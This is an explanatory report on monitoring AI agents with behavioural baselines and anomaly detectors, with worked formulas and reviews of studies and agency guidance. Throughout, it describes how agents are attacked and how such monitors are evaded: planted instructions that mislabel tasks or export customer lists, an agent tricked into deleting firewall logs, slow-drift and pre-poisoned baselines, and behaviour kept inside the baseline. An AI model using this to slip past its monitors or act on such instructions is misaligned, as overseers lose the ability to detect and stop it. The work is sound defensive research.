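Security teams already use user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to build baselines for people and machines, comparing each with its own past behaviour and with its peers. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the UEBA vendor Securonix, wants to extend this practice to agents. He argues that permissions show whether an agent may open a set of files but give little indication of whether opening them makes sense at that moment. He also accepts that a deviation may be misuse, a compromise, a misconfiguration or a legitimate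 change in how people use the agent, so a baseline can only supply leads to investigate.

### Whose behaviour, and which parts of it?

A team first has to choose what the baseline will describe, and the best start is usually one version of one agent doing one type of task. Suppose a company's support agent answers customers' tickets and also compiles a weekly report for managers. A ticket requires one or two customer records, while the report requires thousands. If one baseline covered both tasks, a ticket session that read 3,000 records would look normal.

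The task label should come from something an attacker can't easily change, such as the queue in which the request arrived. If the agent labels its own tasks, planted instructions could make it label a ticket as a report.

Within a task type, the team can compare sessions by user and by organisation, as far as the records allow. If the agent runs 2,000 sessions a week for 250 employees across four task types, each employee averages two sessions of each type a week. That is too few to learn the usual order of calls, though a few months of records may show how much data each employee's sessions normally use. If the agent serves several client companies, separate baselines prevent one client's nightly export from making exports look normal for the others.

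The team then chooses features, the measurable parts of behaviour. For the support agent, they might be these:

| Feature | What the team records | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent calls | First-seen pairs |
| Order | Which call follows which | Transition probabilities |
| Arguments | The text of searches and messages | Embedding distance |
| Data volume | Kilobytes retrieved in a session | Robust deviation |
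| Destinations | Hosts that each tool contacts | First-seen pairs |
| Timing | Seconds between calls | Robust deviation |

Different agents need different measurements. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, part of Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, suggests counting a support agent's outgoing e-mails and retrievals across customers, and tracking a coding agent's rate of code changes and the commands it executes.

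### From a clean period to a threshold

Next, the team collects records from a period when it believes nobody was attacking the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks. The period should include regular peaks, such as the end of the month, and the team should remove records of security tests, outages and known incidents.

The team fits the baseline on the earlier part of this period by calculating whatever each method needs, such as a median or a count of how often one call followed another. The team then scores the sessions from the later part, which shows how high ordinary sessions can score when they were not used to fit the baseline.

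Those scores help to set the threshold. Suppose the later part is one week with 2,000 sessions, and the analysts' alert budget (the number of false alarms they have time to examine) is two a day. They would choose a threshold that flags 14 of the 2,000 sessions. They should also read those 14, because an attack that went unnoticed in the supposedly clean period might well be among them.

A change of model, prompt or tools can suddenly alter an agent's normal behaviour, so the team refits the baseline after each change. This requires a reliable record of changes. Sharif's draft would require a signed event for every deployment. An abrupt shift in behaviour without such an event would then raise an alert.

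Analysts shouldn't attribute every later anomaly to a recorded change, though. If developers add a translation tool, that explains calls to the tool but not uploads to an unfamiliar host. The person who approves the change can write down beforehand which features it should affect.

### Unfamiliar pairs and unusual volumes

The simplest score records whether two things have ever occurred together, such as an agent and a tool, or a tool and a host:

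first-seen score = 1 if the pair never occurred in the baseline, otherwise 0

The choice of pair matters a great deal. A support agent writes to new customers all day, so a first-seen rule on recipients would raise constant alerts. The hosts that its search tool contacts should hardly change. A standard estimate, known as Good–Turing, predicts the number of alerts from the baseline itself:

chance that the next pair is new ≈ pairs seen exactly once ÷ all observations

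If 30 tool-host pairs each occurred only once in 10,000 connections, about 0.3% of future connections should involve a new pair. At 1,000 connections a day, the team can expect about three alerts a day even if there is no attack.

Volumes need a score that a few extreme sessions can't distort. The ordinary z-score uses the mean and the standard deviation, and one very large value inflates both. Robust deviation replaces them with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, the team takes each value's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, and finds the median of those distances:

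robust score = (new value − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose seven ticket sessions retrieved 20, 22, 25, 26, 28, 30 and 400 kilobytes. The last was large because one customer had years of correspondence. A new session then retrieves 60 kilobytes. The mean is 79, so the new session has a slightly negative z-score and looks unremarkable. The median is 26 and the MAD is 4, which gives a robust score of 5.7.

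Agents often repeat themselves exactly. If more than half the sessions retrieve the same amount, the MAD is zero and the formula fails, so the team has to set a minimum value for the MAD.

These scores still apply the same standard at all hours, though an agent may be far busier on Monday mornings than on Sunday nights. AWS recommends its CloudWatch monitoring service, which learns a range of expected values for each measurement, adjusts that range over time, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. AWS expects this to produce fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds, but gives no figures.

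### The order of calls

The method for scoring order comes from research on ordinary programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues defined a program's normal behaviour by short sequences of system calls. They slid a window along a record of normal activity and listed which calls followed which, and at what distance. They then counted how many pairs in a new record were missing from the list. In their example, changing the fourth call in a normal record of eight creates four unfamiliar pairs out of a possible 18, a mismatch rate of 22%.

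Most of their tests involved sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. The researchers sent 112 artificial messages of varying length, content and route. The messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six calls, only about 1,500 different pairs of calls. Normal behaviour was much more regular than the researchers had expected.

With a window of 11, four successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same message to each other, reached 2.3%, higher than some of the attacks. The tests don't provide a realistic false-positive rate, because the researchers kept adding unfamiliar pairs to the list until normal messages produced no new ones, and they had not yet tested a busy mail server.

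Forrest and colleagues recorded only whether a pair had occurred. They suggested that a later version could use frequencies, by treating the calls as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the one before. Applied to agents, this gives a transition probability for each pair of tool calls:

P(next call | current call) = (times the next call followed the current one + 1) ÷ (times any call followed the current one + number of tools)

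Add-one smoothing adds one to each count so that a pair that never occurred does not get a probability of zero. The score is the surprisal, −log₂ P, in bits. Each extra bit means the step is half as likely.

Suppose the support agent has ten tools, and the baseline contains 1,000 "read ticket" calls that were followed by another call. The next call was "search" 700 times, "reply" 290 times and "escalate" 10 times.

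| Next call | Times in the baseline | Smoothed probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 700 | 701 ÷ 1,010 = 69.4% | 0.5 bits |
| Reply | 290 | 291 ÷ 1,010 = 28.8% | 1.8 bits |
| Escalate | 10 | 11 ÷ 1,010 = 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| Export customers | 0 | 1 ÷ 1,010 = 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

With a threshold of eight bits, escalating a ticket would not trigger an alert, but exporting the customer list would. The team should apply the threshold to the highest surprisal in the session as well as to the average, because one unusual step barely raises the average. If 40 ordinary steps score about 1 bit each and one export scores 10, the session's average is only 1.2.

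Suppose the company starts offering customers phone calls. The agent has always had a "schedule call" tool, but has never used it right after reading a ticket. The first time it does, the surprisal is also 10.0 bits, because the formula uses only the counts, and both counts are zero. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to know what each tool can do and whether someone approved the new service. After 20 scheduled calls enter the baseline, the score falls to 5.6 bits and the alerts stop.

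This limits what a team can safely automate. For severe anomalies, AWS describes a containment sequence that first saves the agent's memory and pending work for investigators, then blocks its credentials so that nobody can restart it with the same permissions, and finally warns the systems that depend on it. Triggering this sequence on surprisal alone would also shut down the telephone service on its first day. AWS recommends human review for behavioural anomalies and immediate escalation for security-relevant ones, so the team has to decide in advance which tools and data are relevant to security.

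### The content of calls

A search for a returns policy and a search for an administrator's password can involve the same tool, the same volume and the same order of calls. To compare their content, the team can use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v is:

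distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the baseline contains the search "returns policy for shoes", with the vector (0.8, 0.6). A new search for "refund for damaged boots" at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.04 away from it, while "administrator password" at (−0.6, 0.8) is 1 away.

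The team scores a new text by its distance from the nearest few texts in the baseline. Distance from the average text would be less useful for an agent that handles both shoes and billing, because the average may resemble neither.

Embedding distance can miss small changes that matter. Two payment instructions that differ by one digit of a bank account number will have almost identical vectors. It can also flag harmless messages, such as a customer's question about a lost password. The method needs message content, which many teams don't keep, and the team must refit the baseline whenever it changes the embedding model.

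### Writing down the allowed behaviour

A team can also write a specification of what the agent may and must do, and check its sessions against that. Forrest and colleagues contrasted their method, the first for system calls, with earlier research in which people formally specified a program's permitted operations. They saw being able to simply record normal runs as an advantage.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a draft dated 10 September, adapts specifications to agents by setting out expectations. Each expectation names an event, who should perform it and on what. It also states what triggers the expectation, what must come first, any deadline, how often the event should occur and which records must confirm it. Each expectation has a version, and investigators judge an action by the version in force when it occurred.

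For example, a company might require exactly one supervisor's approval before the support agent pays a refund above $500. Brömme separates the question of whether a matching record exists from the question of whether the logs could have shown one. The answers lead to four possible states:

| State | What it means for the refund |
|---|---|
| Observed | The approval log has a matching approval |
| Unobserved | The log was working throughout and has no approval |
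| Violated | The records show that the agent paid before the supervisor approved |
| Unknown | The log was down for part of the time, or the approver's identity is unclear |

Even "unobserved" does not prove that nobody approved the refund, since a supervisor may have agreed by telephone. The "unknown" state keeps analysts from treating a broken log as misconduct. Brömme also proposes a summary figure, the share of expectations now due that are "observed". If six of eight are observed, the figure is 75%, whether the other two are violations or gaps in the log. He therefore wants teams to report those states separately.

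Records can also contradict each other. The agent may report that a payment failed even though the gateway recorded sending the request and the bank recorded receiving it. If the specification accepts the gateway and bank records together as proof, the payment counts as observed and the contradiction becomes a separate finding.

A language model can help judge whether free text meets an expectation, but the text may contain instructions aimed at the model. Brömme would give the model no access to the rules, credentials or stored evidence, and would treat its output as one claim among others. He reports no tests of this conceptual design, so its detection rate is unknown.

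The support agent shows where specifications and baselines fail:

| Case | Learned baseline | Written specification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exports the customer list for the first time | Flags it | Flags it if exports are not on the list of allowed actions |
| It retrieves 50 times its usual volume with an allowed tool | Flags it | Misses it unless a rule limits the volume |
| It has skipped a required approval since its first day | Misses it, because skipping is normal | Flags it if the approval log was working |
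| It puts another customer's address in one ordinary reply | Probably misses it | Misses it unless a rule links each ticket to one customer's data |
| The company gives it a legitimate new task | Raises a false alarm | Raises a false alarm until someone updates the rules |

Specifications take work to write and maintain, and a general-purpose assistant may have too many legitimate tasks to list. Specifications suit actions that are rare, harmful and easy to describe, such as payments and deletions. Baselines are more useful for quantities and combinations that nobody thought to limit.

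### What the national agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, recommends a system that detects anomalies "using rules or behavioural baselines" and can trigger an alert or pause the agent. It also recommends comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved specification before it acts, and checking the agent's own reports against system logs.

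One example in the guidance involves an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. A baseline would flag the deletion if the agent had never deleted logs before. The guidance also calls for a person to approve any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it, which would stop the deletion even if similar ones had become routine.

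The NCSC followed this in August with interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations to log and monitor agents as part of their security operations, and to make sure that they can halt an agent immediately. Cunningham (2026), in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, a post for the security vendor Darktrace, adds that the NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent. Separate identities matter for baselines as well as attribution. If four agents share an account, its storage log can only show their combined behaviour, and one agent can misbehave without going outside the range that is normal for the other three.

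### Objections to learned baselines

Agents vary by design, which is a serious objection to using a method from 1996. Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences to be stable because most programs have fixed code. An agent's language model chooses each step and may handle the same ticket differently each time. But the task and the available tools still restrict its choices, and a team can measure by how much. In the support example, the average surprisal after "read ticket" is just under 1 bit. If the agent had used all ten tools equally often, every next call would score 3.3 bits and none would be unfamiliar. The order of calls would then be useless as a signal, and the team would have to rely on destinations, volumes or written rules. Many general-purpose assistants will be closer to that case than to the support agent.

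A new agent starts with no history. After only 50 "read ticket" calls, any next call not yet seen scores 5.9 bits, so a routine escalation scores the same as an export of the customer list. The usual remedy is to use the baseline of a peer group, a set of agents with a similar role, until the new agent has enough records. The previous version of the same agent is often the closest peer.

The team can blend the two baselines by treating the peers' behaviour as a fixed number of extra observations. Suppose it counts the established support agent's probabilities as 200 observations and adds the new agent's 50. If the new agent has never escalated or exported anything, an escalation now scores 6.8 bits and an export 10.3, so an eight-bit threshold again flags the export but not the escalation. As the new agent's own records accumulate, the 200 extra observations matter less.

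However, comparing an agent with its peers won't reveal a malicious skill that the whole group has loaded, because every agent will look normal beside the others. An agent might also claim to belong to a group with a looser baseline, so Sharif would require a recognised authority to sign each group's list of members.

Normal behaviour also drifts without any recorded change to the agent. More customers return goods in January, for example, so the agent handles more refunds. AWS distinguishes this kind of change in the inputs from a change in how the agent responds to them. A separate baseline for refund tickets helps because the number of refund sessions can double while each session still looks the same.

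For slower changes, AWS recommends rolling baselines, which drop old records as new ones arrive. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. A baseline that nobody updates will eventually flag every day as abnormal, but a rolling one can come to treat a gradual attack, such as the slow theft of model weights, as normal. If an attacker makes an agent retrieve 2% more data each day, after 60 days it will retrieve more than three times as much as at the start, yet each day's total will be only about 8% above the average of the previous week.

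Sharif's draft therefore requires two baselines and recommends windows of 24 hours and 90 days. A large gap between them is a reason to investigate. The 90-day baseline must not roll forward automatically, or a patient attacker could shift it too. A team can keep an approved copy from before any suspected change and replace it only after someone has reviewed the differences.

The attacker may also have arrived before the team began collecting records. Suppose planted instructions had already made the support agent export the customer list five times after reading a ticket. The surprisal of the next export would fall from 10.0 bits to 7.4, below the eight-bit threshold, and the first-seen rule would no longer raise an alert. A few malicious sessions are enough because the legitimate alternatives to an export, such as escalation, are also rare.

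The best protection is to read the rare events before approving the baseline. In this example, an analyst would need to check only two kinds of next call, the ten escalations and the five exports. The team can also run a fresh copy of the agent on staged tickets in an isolated environment, much as Forrest and colleagues used artificial messages. Any behaviour that appears in production but not in the staged runs needs an explanation. Forrest and colleagues thought a mixture of artificial and real activity would probably work best, since staged tasks will never include everything customers ask for.

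Neither check helps if the agent's model or tools were malicious before the first test. The staged runs would then contain the same behaviour as production. Sharif acknowledges that monitoring cannot detect an agent whose harmful behaviour always stays within its baseline. The team has to find such a compromise by checking the model, skills and other components before deployment.

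## Which features of tool use reveal an attacked agent session?

A team building a baseline must decide whether to keep the content of tool calls, which may include secrets, or only metadata such as names, times and sizes. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much detection depends on that content.

The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which language models carry out 80 tasks with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacked sessions, the attacker changed both the arguments the agent sent to its tools and the results that came back. The attacker changed only the results in 11% and only the arguments in 7%. A changed argument might name a different file, and a changed result might reverse the outcome of a safety check.

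### What content adds to metadata

Zavrak turned each session into a graph, with one node for each tool call. Some links joined consecutive calls. Others joined two calls when text from the first call's result reappeared in the second call's arguments, as happens when an agent reads a file and then emails its contents.

In the metadata version, each node held the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the result. In the content version, each node held embeddings of the arguments and the result. A graph neural network, which updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours, then classified the whole session as benign or attacked.

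Zavrak also tried simpler models that ignore the links. Their only input was the average and maximum of each embedding number across the session's calls, which removes all information about order. Two of them, XGBoost and random forest, combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
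| Graph network | Metadata | 0.640 | – | – |
| Graph network | Content | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Neural network without links | Content | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

Detection depended far more on the content of the calls than on the choice of model. The best two detectors had no information about the order of the calls. Order added little in RAS-Eval because the attacks mostly changed what passed between the agent and its tools, not which tools the agent chose. It could still be useful for detecting other kinds of attack.

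### How a random split inflated the scores

These figures come from tests on unseen tasks. Zavrak trained each detector on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training the neural networks, and tested on the remaining 20%, or about 16 tasks. When Zavrak instead split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898.

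The detector had memorised tasks. RAS-Eval has on average about eight benign and 47 attacked sessions per task. If a task is to set an alarm for seven o'clock, several models will probably call the same tool with the same arguments and receive a reply of the same length. A detector trained on some of these sessions can recognise the rest by their hash and length, and treat other sessions that use the alarm tool as attacks. This does not help it with a task about database records. Content scores fell less on unseen tasks, from 0.992 to 0.891 for one type of graph network.

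If a company's agent repeats a few tasks, a detector can legitimately memorise them, and keeping a separate baseline for each task type has much the same effect. But Zavrak's detector had also trained on attacks against the same tasks, and a company will seldom have records of such attacks. The company therefore can't use either 0.640 or 0.898 to predict how well metadata would work for its own agent.

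### Small changes and short sessions

The graph network was much worse at detecting attacks that changed only the arguments. In one test run, it found 87% of the sessions in which both arguments and results had changed, 82% of those in which only the results had changed, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those in which only the arguments had changed. With so few sessions in the last group, the true recall for it could easily be 25% or 50%.

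Replacing one file path with another barely changes an embedding. The detector also had no access to the user's request, and without it even a person might not realise the agent had opened the wrong file.

Zavrak's second dataset, ATBench, was even harder. It contains 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions, typically with only two or three tool calls each. The graph network reached an AUROC of 0.762 and the random forest 0.784, with a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 21%. Short sessions give a detector less text to judge, and Zavrak adds that some of the attacks are subtle. The sessions use 2,084 different tools, so an unfamiliar tool probably doesn't indicate an attack in this dataset.

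Adding 832 benign sessions from a third source to the two datasets raised XGBoost's AUROC to 0.986. However, the third source had no attacks, so the detector could score well by recognising that source's style. Zavrak does not treat the result as evidence of better detection.

RAS-Eval has a similar problem. Its benign sessions come from eight language models, but all its attacks target one, glm-4-flash. A detector could learn to recognise how glm-4-flash writes instead of signs of an attack. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model. The content might still have done so, but there were too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to test this separately.

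Other evidence suggests that a detector trained on one language model's traces can fail on another's. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested this with six models and 1,198 traces. Detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than guessing. Sanna was looking for backdoors in agents' components, which are a different kind of attack, but a company that changes its agent's model should still retest its detector.

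Attacks also make up 86% of the sessions in RAS-Eval, so a detector that flagged every session would be right 86% of the time. In a real company, attacks should be rare. AUROC and the false-positive rate don't depend directly on this ratio, but each test had only about 120 benign sessions, so a single false alarm changed the false-positive rate by almost a percentage point.

The detectors also needed labelled attacks for training. One graph network trained with 10% of the labels (a few hundred sessions) reached an AUROC of 0.80 on unseen tasks, but only 0.58 with 1%. Training it first on unlabelled benign sessions did not help. A company with no recorded attacks would have to stage some or use a public dataset, whose sessions would differ from its own.

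### Learning a workflow from normal traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns only from normal sessions. It needs only the order of the tool calls and each call's arguments and result, all of which a gateway can record. One of the test agents directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It looks up the list of recognised symptoms, uses a second tool to get recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department.

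TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it occupies in any normal trace, and the system then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. One patient with ankle pain and anxiety might go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, while another goes in the reverse order, so both departments end up on the third level, below the symptom list and the recommendation tool.

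The system then divides each trace into the shortest complete routes through these levels. The first patient's trace becomes two routes, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. This keeps a combination of departments from looking suspicious merely because it is new.

Next, a language model writes a rule for each route. If a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics in one trace and a patient with arm pain goes there in another, the combined rule lists both symptoms as reasons for an orthopaedic visit.

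TraceAegis runs two checks on each new session. It flags the session at once if any route is unfamiliar. Otherwise, a language model compares the session's details with the rules. A session in which the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check but fail the second.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on this agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 benign sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions followed an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with details that did not fit. The results below are for DeepSeek-V3, one of five language models they tried. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and precision (the share of flagged sessions that were abnormal). Those figures are consistent with a test that included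 300 benign sessions.

| Measure | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sequences found | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Mismatched details found | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Recall of the same model without TraceAegis | 78% | 76% |
| Recall with TraceAegis | 96% | 93% |
| False-positive rate with TraceAegis | 3% | 7% |

The check on details depends heavily on the language model. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, TraceAegis found only 64 of the 150 mismatches in purchasing, though it still found every unfamiliar sequence.

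With DeepSeek-V3, removing the levels lowered accuracy from 97% to 71%, because the system then wrote muddled rules that mixed several departments. Removing the written rules lowered it only to 91%.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. A red team, whose job is to attack its own organisation, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before checking the findings, and in another, it ran a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this test.

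All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits the method. A general-purpose assistant may follow a new workflow every day, and the first check would flag each one. A team also has to collect normal traces for every new type of agent and fill in three prompt templates with that agent's scenario and terminology.

New traces can add permitted relations between tools to the learned structure but never remove them. If an attack is included among the normal traces, its route stays permitted until the team deletes that trace and rebuilds the structure. The comparison of details is also lenient, because two lists of conditions match if just one item in each is similar. A request for a laptop and something forbidden could therefore pass because the laptop alone is enough for a match.

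### Detectors built on OpenTelemetry traces

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to classify OpenTelemetry traces as benign, suspicious or malicious, although Zavrak's comparison table lists it as a tree-based classifier. The training data contained 80,851 examples, including about 35,000 traces written by another language model.

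The finished model answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions correctly, up from 43% before training. It did much worse on 30 actual traces, half of them malicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 malicious traces as malicious (60% recall), but also 10 of the 15 benign ones (a 66.7% false-positive rate), making benign traces slightly more likely to get the label. It called all the remaining traces suspicious, so a team that investigated both labels would have examined all 30.

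Del Rosario attributes this to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had seen few ordinary workflows, so it mistook almost any series of steps for an attack. Telling it that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, changed none of the totals. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 30 traces, but the model's failure to recognise any benign trace is unlikely to be due to chance.

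A second detector scored much higher on an easier problem. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for sessions that had gone wrong without an attack. They summarised each OpenTelemetry trace in 16 features, such as step count, token count and duration. XGBoost classified 98% of sessions correctly for a stock-market assistant and 95% for a research assistant. A method that learned only from normal sessions reached 96% and 90%.

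The most useful features were the numbers of tools, steps and agents. These counts were bound to help predict the labels, because Pathak and colleagues had labelled a session abnormal if it called any tool or agent more than once, produced an error or left the expected path. Memorisation may also have helped, since the 4,275 stock-market sessions came from only 525 prompts and they don't mention keeping sessions from the same prompt together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

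The detectors' errors are more relevant to attacks. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 abnormal stock-market sessions in the test, and the method trained on normal sessions missed the same 13 and three more. In many of the missed sessions, the agent took a short wrong path without repetition or errors. An agent that quietly e-mails one file to the wrong person would leave a similar trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about omissions, which hardly change the shape of a session because they look like ordinary text and tool use.

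### Where these methods fit among others

The survey by Wang and colleagues divides detectors of abnormal agent behaviour into those that reduce a session to measurable signals, such as counts, timings or repeated patterns, and those that use a language model to assess the session against the task or a safety requirement. Pathak and colleagues' and Sanna's detectors belong to the first group. Zavrak's detector and TraceAegis, which are not in the survey's comparison, combine elements of both groups. Zavrak's detector calculates signals from the content, while TraceAegis checks the order of calls and then uses a language model to check the details.

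Four of the nine studies Wang and colleagues compare use methods that can produce a result while the agent is still working. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, which is soon enough for threat hunting but too late to stop a payment made during the session.

The survey compares how the methods work but gives no detection scores, so it does not identify a stronger detector. It does describe a system by Mou and colleagues that addresses the changed arguments Zavrak's detector often missed. The system examines each proposed tool call alongside the user's request and the earlier steps. If the user asked for the March report and the agent is about to open the payroll file, the mismatch is visible before the tool runs.

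Wang and colleagues also warn that shortening a long session before judging it can remove the decisive evidence. Zavrak's detector keeps only the first 512 characters of each argument and result, so instructions hidden at the end of a long web page would affect its score only if they changed something else in the session.

Zavrak cites a higher figure for MindGuard, a detector of poisoned tools. Its average precision, a measure of how reliable the alerts are across different thresholds, was 94–99%. The figures are not directly comparable because the test used different data. MindGuard also needs attention weights, internal numbers that indicate which parts of its input a model drew on, and a company that rents its model through an API usually can't obtain them.

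### Evidence for each signal

Reading sensitive data and then sending data out is the pattern that most resembles theft, but none of these studies measures its detection separately. Zavrak uses it to illustrate an attack but reports recall by the part of the call that changed and by broad categories such as jailbreaks, not by sequence of steps. In Del Rosario's few examples, the model detected a chain in which one agent queried a database, a second compressed the data and a third uploaded it. It rated a trace that read a system's account file and contacted an attacker's site as merely suspicious. It also flagged an ordinary workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and e-mailed the report.

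The theft and the report have almost the same sequence of steps, so a hunter can't tell them apart by sequence alone. The hunter would also need to know how sensitive the data was and whether the agent had sent anything to that recipient before.

| Signal | Evidence from attacks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | No separate figure. Some of TraceAegis's unfamiliar sequences probably included one | Agents with thousands of tools often use a new one |
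| Changed order | TraceAegis found 141 of 150 unfamiliar sequences in the clinic and all 150 in purchasing | Both agents followed a fixed workflow |
| Changed argument | Zavrak's graph network found 21 of 57. TraceAegis found 148 of 150 and 130 of 150 sessions with mismatched details, which included false tool results | Depends on message content, and often on knowing what the user asked for |
| Sensitive read, then outward send | No separate figure, only Del Rosario's examples | Ordinary reports follow the same steps |
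| Volume | No separate figure. Result length was one of the metadata features that together reached an AUROC of 0.64 | Pathak and colleagues found step counts useful, but for failures |

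## How many false alarms does anomaly detection produce, and how can they be cut?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and one of those sessions contains an attack. Zavrak's graph network had a recall of 0.769 and a false-positive rate of 0.107. If it did equally well here, it would flag about 1,070 benign sessions a day and catch the attack on roughly three days out of four. Fewer than 0.1% of its alerts would point to the attack. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 89 hours to review one day's alerts.

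If analysts can handle ten false alarms a day, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.001. The table below keeps recall at 0.769 throughout, which is optimistic because raising the threshold would also lower recall.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 1,070 | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 43% |

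Even a better detector would produce many false alarms. XGBoost, which had 93% recall and a 7% false-positive rate in the same study, would raise about 700 a day.

### Why accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem in 2000. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how common the condition is. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people produce about 100 positive results for every one from a sick person. For a detector, the calculation is:

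share of alerts that are real = (a × recall) ÷ (a × recall + (1 − a) × false-positive rate)

Here a is the share of sessions that contain an attack.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. A detector that found every intrusion and wrongly flagged one benign event in 100,000 would be right in 66% of its alerts. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and be right in about 2% of its alerts. Recall has much less effect on the share of alerts that are real. At the lower false-positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers that share only from 66% to 58%.

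He also asked how many false alarms people would tolerate. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. Analysts who no longer trust the alerts may also dismiss real ones.

The same problem affects detectors designed for agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At one attack in 10,000 sessions, the same error rates would give about 2,500 false alerts for every true one. The researchers also changed only the share of benign sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, which moved the share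 of alerts that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%.

Most published tests don't show how many false alarms anomaly detection produces. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of anomaly detectors, including the one for TraceAegis. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with two conventional detectors on 75 scenarios of login activity. The model found 88% of the anomalies, while a rule-based tool found 31% and a statistical one about a quarter. The published rates imply that 51 of the scenarios were anomalous and that the model wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones. At that rate, 10,000 normal cases would produce more than 800 false alarms. The rule-based tool wrongly flagged one normal scenario and the statistical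 tool none. Twenty-four normal scenarios are too few to show whether any of the three would stay within a realistic alert budget.

### Why detectors do worse outside the laboratory

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives another reason why anomaly detection disappoints in practice. Network intrusion detection does not fit the closed-world assumption behind much of machine learning. A detector that learns only from normal examples must treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the examples cover every kind of normal activity. On a real network they never do, because people keep installing software, changing jobs and starting projects.

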